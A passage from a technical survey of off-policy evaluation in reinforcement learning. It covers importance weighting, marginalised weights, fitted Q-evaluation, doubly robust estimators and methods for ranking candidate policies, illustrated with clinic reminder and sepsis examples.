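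Even a policy that closely resembles the clinicians' can lose nearly all its data. A network that Pei and colleagues trained only to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences from the fitted behaviour model multiplied over the stay. The "clinician" policy had an effective sample size of 500 out of 500 because it was the behaviour model itself, which makes every weight 1, so this result is not evidence that the model describes the doctors correctly.

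The study's headline result is that the main policy beats the clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1. This figure comes from a doubly robust estimator, which uses the weights to correct a fitted model's predictions. The effective sample size is 1.9, which leaves very little evidence for correcting the model. The same estimator gave choosing treatments at random a value of −1.50, below the lowest possible score of −1. Pei and colleagues caution that knowing the target policy's exact probabilities makes off-policy evaluation applicable but does not make it precise.

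Effective sample sizes are similarly small in other hospital data. Pei and colleagues cite an intensive-care study with an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 admissions, and *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports 94 from 44,894 stroke patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) describe a sepsis policy with an effective sample size of a few dozen from 3,855 patients. So evaluation before deployment must work from small effective samples when it uses trajectory weights, even if the log is large.

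Gottesman and colleagues conclude that observational data will be most reliable for refining existing practice, since the effective sample size is larger when a policy stays close to what clinicians do. Pei and colleagues applied this idea at a second hospital, with 571 patients and a simpler set of actions. They blended each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour until the weights passed fixed checks, including an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients used for checking. In groups of about 190 patients, three comparison policies then had effective sample sizes of at least 97. But the results now applied to the blended policies rather than the original ones, and the main policy's advantage over the clinicians shrank to 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

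### Weights for situations instead of histories

Two patients may reach the same situation by different routes. If only the present situation matters for what happens next, an evaluator can ignore the routes and ask how much more often the target policy would produce this situation and action at this point. Marginalised importance sampling replaces the product of ratios with that single one:

$$w_t(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_t(s,a)}$$

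Here d stands for the probability of being in situation s and taking action a at decision t under each policy. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) proposed weights of this kind for problems without a fixed end, where ordinary weights can have infinite variance.

If each reminder affects only the next appointment, the marginalised weight is 4.5 for a call and 0.125 for a text at each of the ten decisions, and the factor of 1.2 million falls to about 4. In the home-visit simulation, the variance of the marginalised weight rose only from 0.13 at four decisions to 6.28 at 64, and the typical error at 64 decisions was 13% of the true value.

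This gain depends on the recorded situation containing everything from the past that affects the future. If repeated calls annoy patients and the log does not record annoyance, the method will estimate the effect of the tenth call from how patients responded to calls after mostly getting texts, and will overestimate the new policy's value. Trajectory weights avoid this error because they depend on the whole history.

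Marginalised weights must also be estimated even when the behaviour policy is known, because they depend on how often each policy reaches each situation. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate them by repeated fitting. They start with a guess at the weights, apply it to the logged steps, and work out which situations and actions would follow under the target policy. They then mix these with the policy's starting situations to get the next guess. With unlimited data and a model that can represent the true weights, each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ.

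The method needs no explicit behaviour policy. It also avoids the assumption, made by many earlier methods, that a second family of functions is rich enough to expose any error in the weights. It still needs coverage, but where coverage fails, a modified version counts only the rewards earned before the target policy first leaves the covered region. If no reward is negative, this gives a cautious underestimate of the policy's value.

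Marginalised weights can increase variance even when they are known exactly. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, constructed a two-decision problem in which the variance is 0.23 for ordinary weights, 0.27 for per-decision weights and 0.32 for marginalised ones. Weighting each reward differently changes how the errors at different decisions combine, and they may reinforce one another. Under fairly common conditions, marginalised weights still have lower variance over long horizons, because the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon, while that of the marginalised version can grow only with its square.

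The survey describes the use of such weights on the first HeartSteps trial, which randomly sent or withheld activity suggestions up to five times a day for 42 days. The analysis covered 37 people. The chance of a suggestion was 0.6 at each available decision, so the chance that someone got one at 100 such decisions in a row was less than one in 10²². Trajectory weights for a policy of always sending suggestions would therefore almost certainly all have been zero. Marginalised weights did produce estimates for several policies. Compared with sending no suggestions, sending them only at home or at work appeared to add about 55 steps (22% of the average) in the half hour after each decision, though the 95% interval just included zero.

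## Predicting a new policy's results with a learned model

Instead of reweighting its log, the clinic can fit a model that predicts how likely a patient is to attend after each kind of reminder, then average the predictions over the reminders the new policy would send. Researchers call this the direct method. With r̂(s, a) for the predicted reward of action a in situation s, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a)$$

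The simplest model is the pair of attendance rates in the log, 70% for calls and 50% for texts. For a policy that calls 90% of patients and texts the rest, it predicts an attendance rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as reweighting. The two methods differ when the log also includes patient details such as age. If no 34-year-old ever got a call, reweighting has no records for that case, but a model can estimate the attendance rate from calls to patients of similar ages.

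The same ability lets a model produce figures for actions nobody has tried. Suppose the clinic's model predicts attendance from the cost of a reminder, which is 5 cents for a text and $2 for a call, and the clinic enters $40 for a home visit. A straight line through the two known points predicts 460% attendance, which is impossible. A curve that levels off at 100% predicts almost perfect attendance, which looks plausible but has no more evidence behind it. Jiang and Li consider this the main weakness of prediction methods, because the size of the bias generally can't be determined from the log.

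### Fitted Q-evaluation

With several decisions, a model must also predict what an action leads to later. Let Q_t(s, a) be the average total reward from decision t onwards if the agent takes action a in situation s and the target policy makes every later decision. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates this function backwards from the last decision, after which there is nothing left to earn. At each step, it fits a function f to the log by least squares:

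$$\hat Q_t=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(s^i_t,a^i_t)-R^i_t-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s^i_{t+1})\,\hat Q_{t+1}(s^i_{t+1},a')\Big)^2$$

The regression's target is the recorded reward plus the average of the predicted later rewards over the actions that the target policy might take next. The formula doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to know them.

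Suppose the clinic sends each patient two reminders, one for each of two appointments. In the log, attendance is 70% after a call, but 60% if the previous reminder was also a call. Attendance after a text is 50% regardless of the previous reminder. The target policy calls 90% of the time and texts otherwise, so a patient who was called first will keep the second appointment with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, and one who was texted first will keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. The expected number of appointments kept is 0.70 + 0.59 = 1.29 after a first call and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18 after a first text. The policy's value is 0.9 × 1.29 + 0.1 × 1.18, or about 1.28 appointments out of two.

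With ten reminders, this method doesn't need any patient who got ten calls. If only the previous reminder matters, it needs patients who got two calls in a row, and a log of 100 patients contains about 36 such pairs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives error bounds that show this advantage. The bound for trajectory weights grows with the square root of the largest possible weight, and that weight is 3.4 million for the clinic. The bound for a close relative of fitted Q-evaluation instead uses the largest ratio for any single situation and action, which is about 20 here.

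The second bound depends on a demanding assumption about the model. In problems without a fixed end, the evaluator repeats the regression until the answer settles. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the answer may never settle. This can happen even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer exactly.

In a small example, situation A always leads to B, B always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model has one adjustable number, w, and predicts w for A and 2w for B, which is correct when w is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the regression's target in both situations is 1.98 times the old w. If the log has the same number of steps from A and B, each round of least squares multiplies w by 1.188. Starting from 1, w reaches 31 after 20 rounds and keeps growing.

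The regression fails because its target is the same number for A and B, which the model can represent only if w is 0. Bellman completeness rules this out by assuming that, for any function the model can represent, it can also represent the target that function produces for the next regression. Jiang and Xie note that a more flexible model may violate this assumption more badly. A fixed horizon prevents endless growth, but *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) explains that without completeness, errors can still multiply from one decision to the next.

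*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the situations the target policy would visit. In the example, an agent starting in A spends 99% of its discounted time in B. With those weights, each round multiplies w by 0.992, so w shrinks towards the correct answer. But the evaluator has to estimate the weights from the same log.

Even when the regression converges, Jiang and Xie show that the error in the estimated value is the sum of the model's discounted one-step errors along the target policy's path. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to an error of 1 in the estimated value.

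### Running the policy in a learned environment

An evaluator can also fit a model of the environment, which predicts the next situation as well as the reward. The evaluator takes a starting situation from the log, draws an action from the target policy, and uses the model to predict the reward and the next situation. The evaluator then repeats the last two steps from each new situation until the trajectory ends. The estimate is the average total reward over many such runs.

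Each predicted situation is the input to the next prediction, so an early mistake can lead the run into situations that the log barely covers, where the model is less accurate. If a model is right 98% of the time at each step, only 36% of runs are free of mistakes after 50 steps. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) found in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that learned models worked well on small problems with plenty of data, but could be among the worst prediction methods when the situation was an image.

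More varied training data has since improved these models. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, pretrained one on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 simulated environments, then adapted it to 15 logs from three simulated robots that it had not encountered. Its value estimates had a lower average error than those of every other method they tested. However, the same pretraining made a simpler type of model worse. Their model's predictions are also limited to a fixed range taken from its training data, so it cannot predict far more extreme outcomes.

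An evaluator can detect unreliable predictions by training several models on the same log and running the policy in each. The models are likely to differ where data are scarce but should agree elsewhere. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault et al., 2025) uses the median of the simulated rewards as the estimate and their spread as a warning. In the paper's tests, the average error was less than a quarter of fitted Q-evaluation's.

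Those tests favoured the method because Fellows and colleagues collected logs with broad coverage and evaluated policies trained to cope with differences among the models' predictions. For policies trained in other ways, they don't expect the estimates to be accurate and use them only to compare candidates. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since models of the same design can err in the same direction when they extrapolate.

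### Correcting a prediction with the log

The doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it. For a single decision, the true average reward r equals the prediction r̂ plus the prediction's error, so in any situation s the target policy earns

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat r(s,a)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big]$$

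The model supplies the first sum on the right. The second is a policy value with the prediction error in place of the reward, so importance sampling can estimate it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a)+w_i\big(R_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the clinic fitted its model to last year's records, and the model correctly predicts an attendance rate of 0.5 for texts but wrongly predicts 0.6 for calls. The model alone estimates the new policy's value at 0.59. For the 20 calls in the log, the model predicts 12 attendances, but 14 patients attended. Each of the two extra patients has a weight of 4.5, so together they add 9 attendances per 100 reminders and bring the estimate back to 0.68.

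If the weights are right, this correction removes the bias of any model. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. That is why the estimator is called doubly robust. When both are wrong, some of the error remains. If the clinic mistakenly believed that its software made calls with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, each call's weight would fall to 2.25 and the estimate would be only 0.635.

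The correction also requires records that were not used to fit the model. A model flexible enough to reproduce every outcome in the log has no errors on those records, so the correction would change nothing even if the model predicted new cases badly.

The log also can't be used to correct a prediction about something it doesn't contain. Suppose the new policy replaced its remaining texts with home visits, and the model predicted 80% attendance for them. The estimator would correct the prediction for calls and return 0.71. If only 40% of patients actually attended after a visit, the true value would be 0.67, but the log would contain no evidence of the mistake. The correction also fails under confounding, because it relies on the same misleading records as the model.

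For several decisions, Jiang and Li apply the correction at each step, working backwards:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+w_t\Big(R_t+\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here w_t is the ratio for decision t alone, and V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. The estimate remains unbiased, but the ratios still multiply along the trajectory. Jiang and Li prove that a good model removes only the variance that comes from the logged policy's choice of actions. The weights still amplify the randomness in how patients respond.

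For the clinic's ten reminders, this remaining variance is very large. Even if the model were perfect, a doubly robust estimate from 100 patients would have a standard error of about 58 appointments. The perfect model's own prediction would have no error, so in this case the correction would only add error.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept some bias to reduce variance. Their weighted version divides by the average weight, as weighted importance sampling does. A second method, MAGIC, uses the correction for the early part of each trajectory and the model's prediction for the rest. It blends the estimates from different switching points to minimise the expected error. In their simulations, MAGIC's squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

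In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently the best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation did best most often, but it came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone was the best prediction method when data were scarce. Corrected estimates were more accurate than plain prediction when the model was badly wrong or the log was large, but they were often less accurate when outcomes were random or the behaviour policy was unknown. In the longest task, an Atari driving game with up to 1,000 decisions, no prediction method was convincingly better than averaging the rewards in the log.

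### Choosing the settings without a live test

Someone fitting these models has to choose the size of the network, how fast it learns and when to stop training. Voloshin and colleagues took these settings from earlier publications, released code or the methods' inventors. Developers of new estimators often test several settings on problems with known answers. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) describes choosing the settings that gave the smallest error over five pilot runs. A hospital evaluating a new policy can't do this, because it would have to run the policy to learn the right answer.

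One might instead check the predictions on held-back records. Each estimate of future reward should equal, on average, the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation, so the obvious test is to square the differences and choose the model with the smallest total. But this test can reject the correct model. Imagine that a first reminder leaves half the patients willing and half fed up, and that at their one later appointment all the willing patients attend and none of the fed-up ones do. The correct estimates are 50% before the reminder takes effect, then 100% or 0%. A worse model gives 60%, then 75% or 35%:

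| Model | Average squared difference at the first step | At the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 50%, then 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong: 60%, then 75% or 35% | 0.0425 | 0.0925 | 0.135 |

The test selects the wrong model because it penalises estimates that change in response to real new information. Removing the penalty directly would require two independent outcomes from the same situation and action, and a log usually has only one. An analyst can instead estimate the penalty with another regression, but that regression has its own settings to choose.

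Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, avoid squaring the differences. Write δ_i for the one-step difference under candidate Q_i:

$$\delta_i=Q_i(s,a)-R-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_i(s',a')$$

For the true Q, this difference averages zero after every situation and action, so it also averages zero when multiplied by any function of them. The method, LSTD-Tournament, multiplies each candidate's differences by every candidate function in turn and averages each set of products over the log. A candidate's score is its largest average, ignoring sign, and the method selects the candidate with the smallest score. In the example above, the correct model scores 0 and the wrong one 0.1.

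Liu and colleagues tested this method on a simulated hopping robot, with 3,200 logged steps and 15 candidate simulators that differed in gravity or random noise. The method was reliable throughout, while some other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when the true environment changed. It also generally outperformed more elaborate methods that used more information from the simulators. But its accuracy fell when none of the candidates matched the true environment, and most methods did worse as coverage shrank.

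The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament can also become very weak when candidates are nearly alike, which is common when an analyst compares similar settings. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, therefore multiply by the difference between two candidates. If one candidate is close to the truth, this difference is close to the other's error and so is a good test of it. They add a penalty for imperfect comparisons and prove that the chosen candidate is nearly as good as the best available, even if all of them are wrong. The simplest version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on the hopping robot and about equal on a standard benchmark. This version's guarantee requires a condition on the environment and the log. A second version removes the condition but needs estimated importance weights.

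These methods let evaluators choose settings from the log alone, which Voloshin and colleagues had identified as a missing capability. However, the methods can't show whether the best candidate is good enough to trust.

### An estimator trained on invented problems

*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, October 2026) introduces InCOPE, a neural network that removes the need to tune an estimator for each new log. It is trained on thousands of artificial problems, each with a simulated log, a target policy and the policy's exact value, which a computer can calculate because the environment is known. For a new problem, the network takes a summary of the log and the target policy and estimates the policy's value without further training.

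Yu and colleagues compared it with six established estimators on small simulated problems. These are the average absolute errors for InCOPE networks trained separately for each type of problem, and for three of the established methods:

| Problem | Logged trajectories | Weighted per-decision importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation | Learned environment | InCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a grid | 4–32 | 1.519 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.765 |
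| Treating a tumour | 8–48 | 1.229 | 2.329 | 1.686 | 0.682 |
| Dispatching vehicles | 4–24 | 0.566 | 13.248 | 1.368 | 0.318 |
| Treating sepsis | 24–160 | 0.199 | 0.467 | 0.211 | 0.065 |

InCOPE's error on each of the four problems was 20% to 67% lower than that of the best established method. Fitted Q-evaluation did badly on three of them, although it had done well with scarce data in 2019.

Much of InCOPE's accuracy comes from the artificial problems. When Yu and colleagues trained a version that received no information from the log, its error on the grid was only slightly higher than the full network's on the same tests (0.812 compared with 0.785). On sepsis, the error was 0.093 without the log and 0.072 with it, so even without patient records the network appears to have been more accurate than the established estimators that used them. The log mattered much more for tumours and vehicles.

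This is useful if the artificial problems resemble the real one, but dangerous otherwise. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in the training problems with random numbers, the error on tumours rose from 0.66 to 3.83, higher than for any established method in the main comparison. A hospital using such a network would no longer have to choose a learning rate for each log, but someone would have to choose the artificial patients to train it on, and a log of 24 real patients offers little evidence for that choice.

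## Ranking candidates instead of estimating their values

Comparing candidate policies only requires ranking them, and Dereventsov and colleagues argue that this is possible even when a log is too small to estimate their values reliably. Estimates from a small log are skewed towards the situations and actions it contains, but the ranking can still be correct if the estimates are biased "in the same way".

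The procedure uses the log to compute a score for each candidate, then sorts the candidates by score. The score only has to be higher for candidates with higher true values. An evaluator can therefore rank ten candidates by computing ten scores, without comparing each of the 45 pairs separately.

The ranking can be wrong if the errors in the estimated values differ between candidates. Estimates for candidates that take different actions depend on different records in the log, which may cover one candidate's actions well and another's hardly at all.

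### The Limited Data Estimator

Dereventsov and colleagues propose a score of their own for problems with a single decision, the Limited Data Estimator (LDE):

$$V_{\text{LDE}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(R_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\,\pi(a_i\mid s_i)+\sum_{a}\hat r(s_i,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_i)\Big]$$

This is the doubly robust estimator with one change. It multiplies each prediction error by the target policy's probability of the logged action, instead of by the importance weight. The evaluator therefore doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and no single record can dominate the score. In their experiments, the prediction r̂ is simply the average logged reward, because they assume that the log is too small to support anything better. The score is then

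$$V_{\text{LDE}}(\pi)=\hat r+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\hat r)\,\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

A policy's score rises when it would repeat actions that did better than average and falls when it would repeat actions that did worse. Without subtracting the average, repeating any action with a positive reward would raise the score, even if that action did worse than average.

In the clinic's log, average attendance is 54%. The 20 calls brought 3.2 more attendances than that average implies, and the 80 texts brought 3.2 fewer. The new policy, which calls 90% of patients, scores 0.54 + (0.9 × 3.2 − 0.1 × 3.2)/100, or about 0.57. The present policy scores 0.52. Reweighting ranked the two policies in the same order, but its estimates of 0.68 and 0.54 were 14 points apart, while these scores are less than 5 points apart.

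Dereventsov and colleagues state that the LDE is unbiased if every action is equally likely to appear in the log in each situation. Their proof loses a factor along the way. With n equally likely actions and a constant baseline, the average score is actually

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{LDE}}(\pi)\right]=\hat r+\frac{V(\pi)-\hat r}{n}$$

With ten actions and a baseline of 0.5, policies worth 0.9 and 0.7 would score 0.54 and 0.52 on average. These scores are poor estimates of value, but the bias doesn't change the policies' order because the formula shrinks every candidate's distance from the baseline by the same factor.

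Under uniform logging, however, the LDE has no advantage over the doubly robust estimator. With n actions, every importance weight is n times the target policy's probability, so the doubly robust correction is n times the LDE's, and the two methods rank the candidates identically. Dereventsov and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They used randomly generated behaviour policies in one experiment because uniform logging would have made the two methods' results coincide.

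### How many records are enough

The paper's main theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the LDE orders two policies correctly. For N records, |A| actions and a largest possible difference R between a reward and the baseline, it is

$$p_{\text{correct}}\ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{N^2\,\big(V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)\big)^2}{8\,|A|^4R^2}\right)$$

For a value gap of 0.1 and R = 1, this bound guarantees 95% reliability with 196 records for two actions and about 4,900 for ten. The N² is surprising because doubling the number of records would quadruple the exponent, while for ordinary averages it only doubles it.

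The proof in the appendix does not establish this formula, because it ends with m²/n² in place of N²/|A|⁴, where n is the number of actions and m is the number of them logged in each situation. Since m cannot exceed n, additional records stop improving the guarantee once the log contains every action. Even then, a value gap of 0.1 gives a guaranteed probability of only 0.12%. Two policies' values can differ by at most 2R, so the guarantee can never exceed 39%, which is below the 50% chance from a coin toss.

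The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far random quantities stray from their averages, to the whole estimate as if it were a single draw. It therefore gets no benefit from averaging many records. Applying the same inequality to N independent records, with uniform logging and a baseline fixed in advance, gives

$$p_{\text{correct}}\ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{N\,\big(V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)\big)^2}{2\,|A|^2R^2}\right)$$

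By this formula, 95% reliability requires about 2,400 records for two actions and 60,000 for ten, or 12 times as many as the published theorem implies. Such limits are conservative, and many comparisons will succeed with fewer records, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a few hundred are enough.

### Tests of the Limited Data Estimator

The experiments support the LDE more strongly than the theory does. In one simulation with 100 situations and 100 actions, Dereventsov and colleagues generated pairs of random policies and measured the correlation between the estimated and true differences in value. With one record per situation, the correlation was 0.36 for the LDE, 0.23 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.17 for importance sampling. With ten records per situation, the correlations rose to 0.76, 0.59 and 0.46.

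The behaviour policies in this simulation were also random, so they favoured good actions no more than bad ones. Leaving out the importance weights removed a source of noise without systematically helping either policy.

Dereventsov and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots from a software package called PyBullet. For each robot, they trained five policies with different algorithms and scored each estimator by the share of the ten pairs it put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the averages over 225 tests per robot, with importance sampling under its other name, inverse propensity scoring:

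| Task | LDE | Doubly robust | Inverse propensity scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.825 | 0.783 | 0.793 |
| Swinging up a pole | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.769 |
| Reaching with an arm | 0.708 | 0.682 | 0.669 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.616 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.756 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.750 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.728 | 0.673 | 0.610 |
| Humanoid | 0.764 | 0.884 | 0.876 |

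The LDE was best on six of the eight tasks. Its lead was often small, and it lost clearly on the humanoid, the most complex robot.

The way the log was collected matters more than these differences. Each log held one run of up to 100 steps from each of the five candidates, so collecting it required deploying every policy that the method was supposed to judge before deployment. A candidate's own run counts heavily in its score, because the candidate would largely repeat the same actions. The test therefore comes close to comparing five live results. An obvious alternative would be to sort the candidates by the reward each earned in its own run, but Dereventsov and colleagues do not report how well that works.

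### When the errors are not alike

A small example shows what happens when the log favours some actions. Suppose that three treatments earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 for every patient, and that doctors have rarely used the best one. The average logged reward is 0.461. For a policy that always gives treatment a, the score from an unlimited log is r̂ + μ(a)(r(a) − r̂), where μ(a) is that treatment's share of the log:

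| Treatment | True reward | Share of the log | LDE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2% | 0.47 |
| B | 0.9 | 49% | 0.68 |
| C | 0 | 49% | 0.24 |

The LDE wrongly ranks B well above A, and more records of the same kind would only make it do so more consistently. It moves each treatment's score towards the baseline by a different factor, so the rarely used treatment looks average however well it works. Weighted importance sampling would score A at 1.0 and B at 0.9 from any log that contained both treatments, and about 87% of logs with 100 patients would contain both.

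The clinic's log was also uneven, but the LDE still got the order right because there were only two kinds of reminder, so when one is above average, the other must be below it. With three or more actions, two can be above average, and the more common one can then score higher than the better one.

Dereventsov and colleagues regard uniform logging as a mild assumption when data are limited. It may be mild for software that explores at random, but doctors repeat the treatments they trust. The LDE is least fair to policies that use treatments doctors rarely chose, and a promising new policy is likely to be one of them.

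### Scoring a ranking

Researchers who test ranking methods need to measure how far a ranking is from the truth. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If d_i is the difference between candidate i's estimated and true positions among K candidates, with no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed order, and 0 on average for random orders. Because it counts every candidate equally, it can be high even when the top-ranked candidate is a disastrous choice. Suppose an estimator puts the worst of 96 policies first and the other 95 in perfect order behind it. The rank correlation is 0.94, but a hospital that adopted the top-ranked policy would get the worst one.

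The problem shows up in regret@k, the value lost by keeping only the k top-ranked candidates and then using the best of them. In this example, regret@1 is at its maximum and regret@2 is zero. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so that 0 means no loss and 1 means the greatest possible loss. This makes results comparable across tasks with different reward scales.

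A low regret@5 is useful only to someone who can find the best of the five top-ranked candidates by other means, such as a short live trial.

### Rankings of simulated robots

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested whether estimators that rank policies well also estimate their values well. Their benchmark, DOPE, contains simulated control tasks, each with a log and between 10 and 96 candidate policies. They ran each policy to measure its true value.

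In one group of tasks, the data is nearly ideal because the logs come from agents that were still learning and tried many actions, and the candidates learned from those same logs. In the other group, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations or a single expert policy, and the candidates did not learn from them. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on the nearly ideal data and 0.25 on the more realistic data. No method came close to a perfect score on any measure.

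The best method also depended on the metric. On the realistic tasks, one version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had higher rank correlations. An estimator's accuracy on values is therefore weak evidence of how well it ranks candidates.

Bias does not always affect the candidates' estimates equally. Where fitted Q-evaluation did badly, it severely overestimated the values of poor policies, an error that can place bad candidates above good ones. Learned models of the environment tended to fail differently, by giving all the candidates similar values.

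Candidates' value estimates are more likely to share the same errors when the candidates resemble the behaviour policy. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared policies from several training algorithms. For two algorithms that keep a policy close to the logged behaviour, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks. For a third, which lets the policy move further from that behaviour, it was quite low on the hardest tasks. Even so, using the ranking to choose a policy usually led to lower regret than picking the middling candidate.

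Methods have improved since 2021. Yin and colleagues say that energy-based transition models, a type of learned environment published in 2024, perform significantly better on DOPE than any earlier method. But an evaluator can't tell from a better average score whether the errors on a new log will be similar across candidates, because checking that requires the candidates' true values.

### Rankings of simulated patients

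Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a choice that hospitals would face in practice. Training the same algorithm with different settings gives many policies, and someone has to pick one without trying them on patients. They trained 96 policies on a simplified simulation of sepsis, in which an agent can give or withhold antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation. Survival earns 1 and death earns −1. They then ranked the policies using a separate log of 10,000 simulated patients who had received random treatments, and repeated the experiment ten times:

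| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned environment | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |

The learned environment consistently underestimated the policies' values, scoring nearly all of them close to zero, but still ranked the policies reasonably well. This is the best support here for ranking candidates with biased estimates. A hospital should still score its current policy with the same method, because comparing these low estimates with its doctors' recorded results would make the candidates look worse than they are.

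The values predicted by the policies' own training algorithm were nearly useless for ranking them, with a correlation below 0.3. The doubly robust method sometimes chose a policy more than 0.5 worse than the best, on a scale with a range of only 2. With every method, the top-ranked policy was often not the best one, but regret@5 and regret@10 were close to zero.

Fitted Q-evaluation takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of regressions for each candidate, while weighted importance sampling can use one fitted behaviour model for all of them. Tang and Wiens used importance sampling to cut 96 candidates to 24, then fitted Q-evaluation to choose among those. This combined method matched or beat fitted Q-evaluation on the full set, with about a quarter of the computation. When the log had only 500 patients, it did worse than fitted Q-evaluation alone, probably because the noisy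 first stage discarded good policies.

Regret generally fell as the log grew, and the main experiment used 10,000 simulated patients, so these results do not show that ranking works from very small samples. The log also had unusually good coverage because treatments were chosen at random, which no hospital does for sepsis. When Tang and Wiens replaced the random treatments with a near-optimal policy that experimented only 10% of the time, regret rose slightly. The simulation is short and simple, with at most 20 decisions and no missing measurements, so ranking candidates from real records could be much harder.

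There is little evidence from real patients to check such rankings against. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* notes that policies often do well in development but fail once deployed, and that the field has no standard way to choose their settings. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on past records and found that only three had tested those policies in a prospective human trial.

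### Ranking by likeness to an expert

An evaluator may have records of good decisions but not of their outcomes. *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Da, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) presents POPR-EABC, a method that ranks candidates by how closely they behave like an expert, without using rewards.

It takes situations from a sample of the expert's trajectories, finds out what the candidate would do in each, and measures the similarity between the two sets of actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeats this for several samples. From the average and spread of the similarities, it then builds a probability distribution for θ, the chance that the candidate acts as the expert would. The candidate with the highest average θ ranks first. Da and colleagues compared the method with established estimators and with a plain measure of agreement between each candidate's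 actions and the expert's. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Task | Fitted Q-evaluation | BayesDICE (marginalised weights) | Plain agreement | POPR-EABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving out of a valley | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −0.10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Walking on two legs | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

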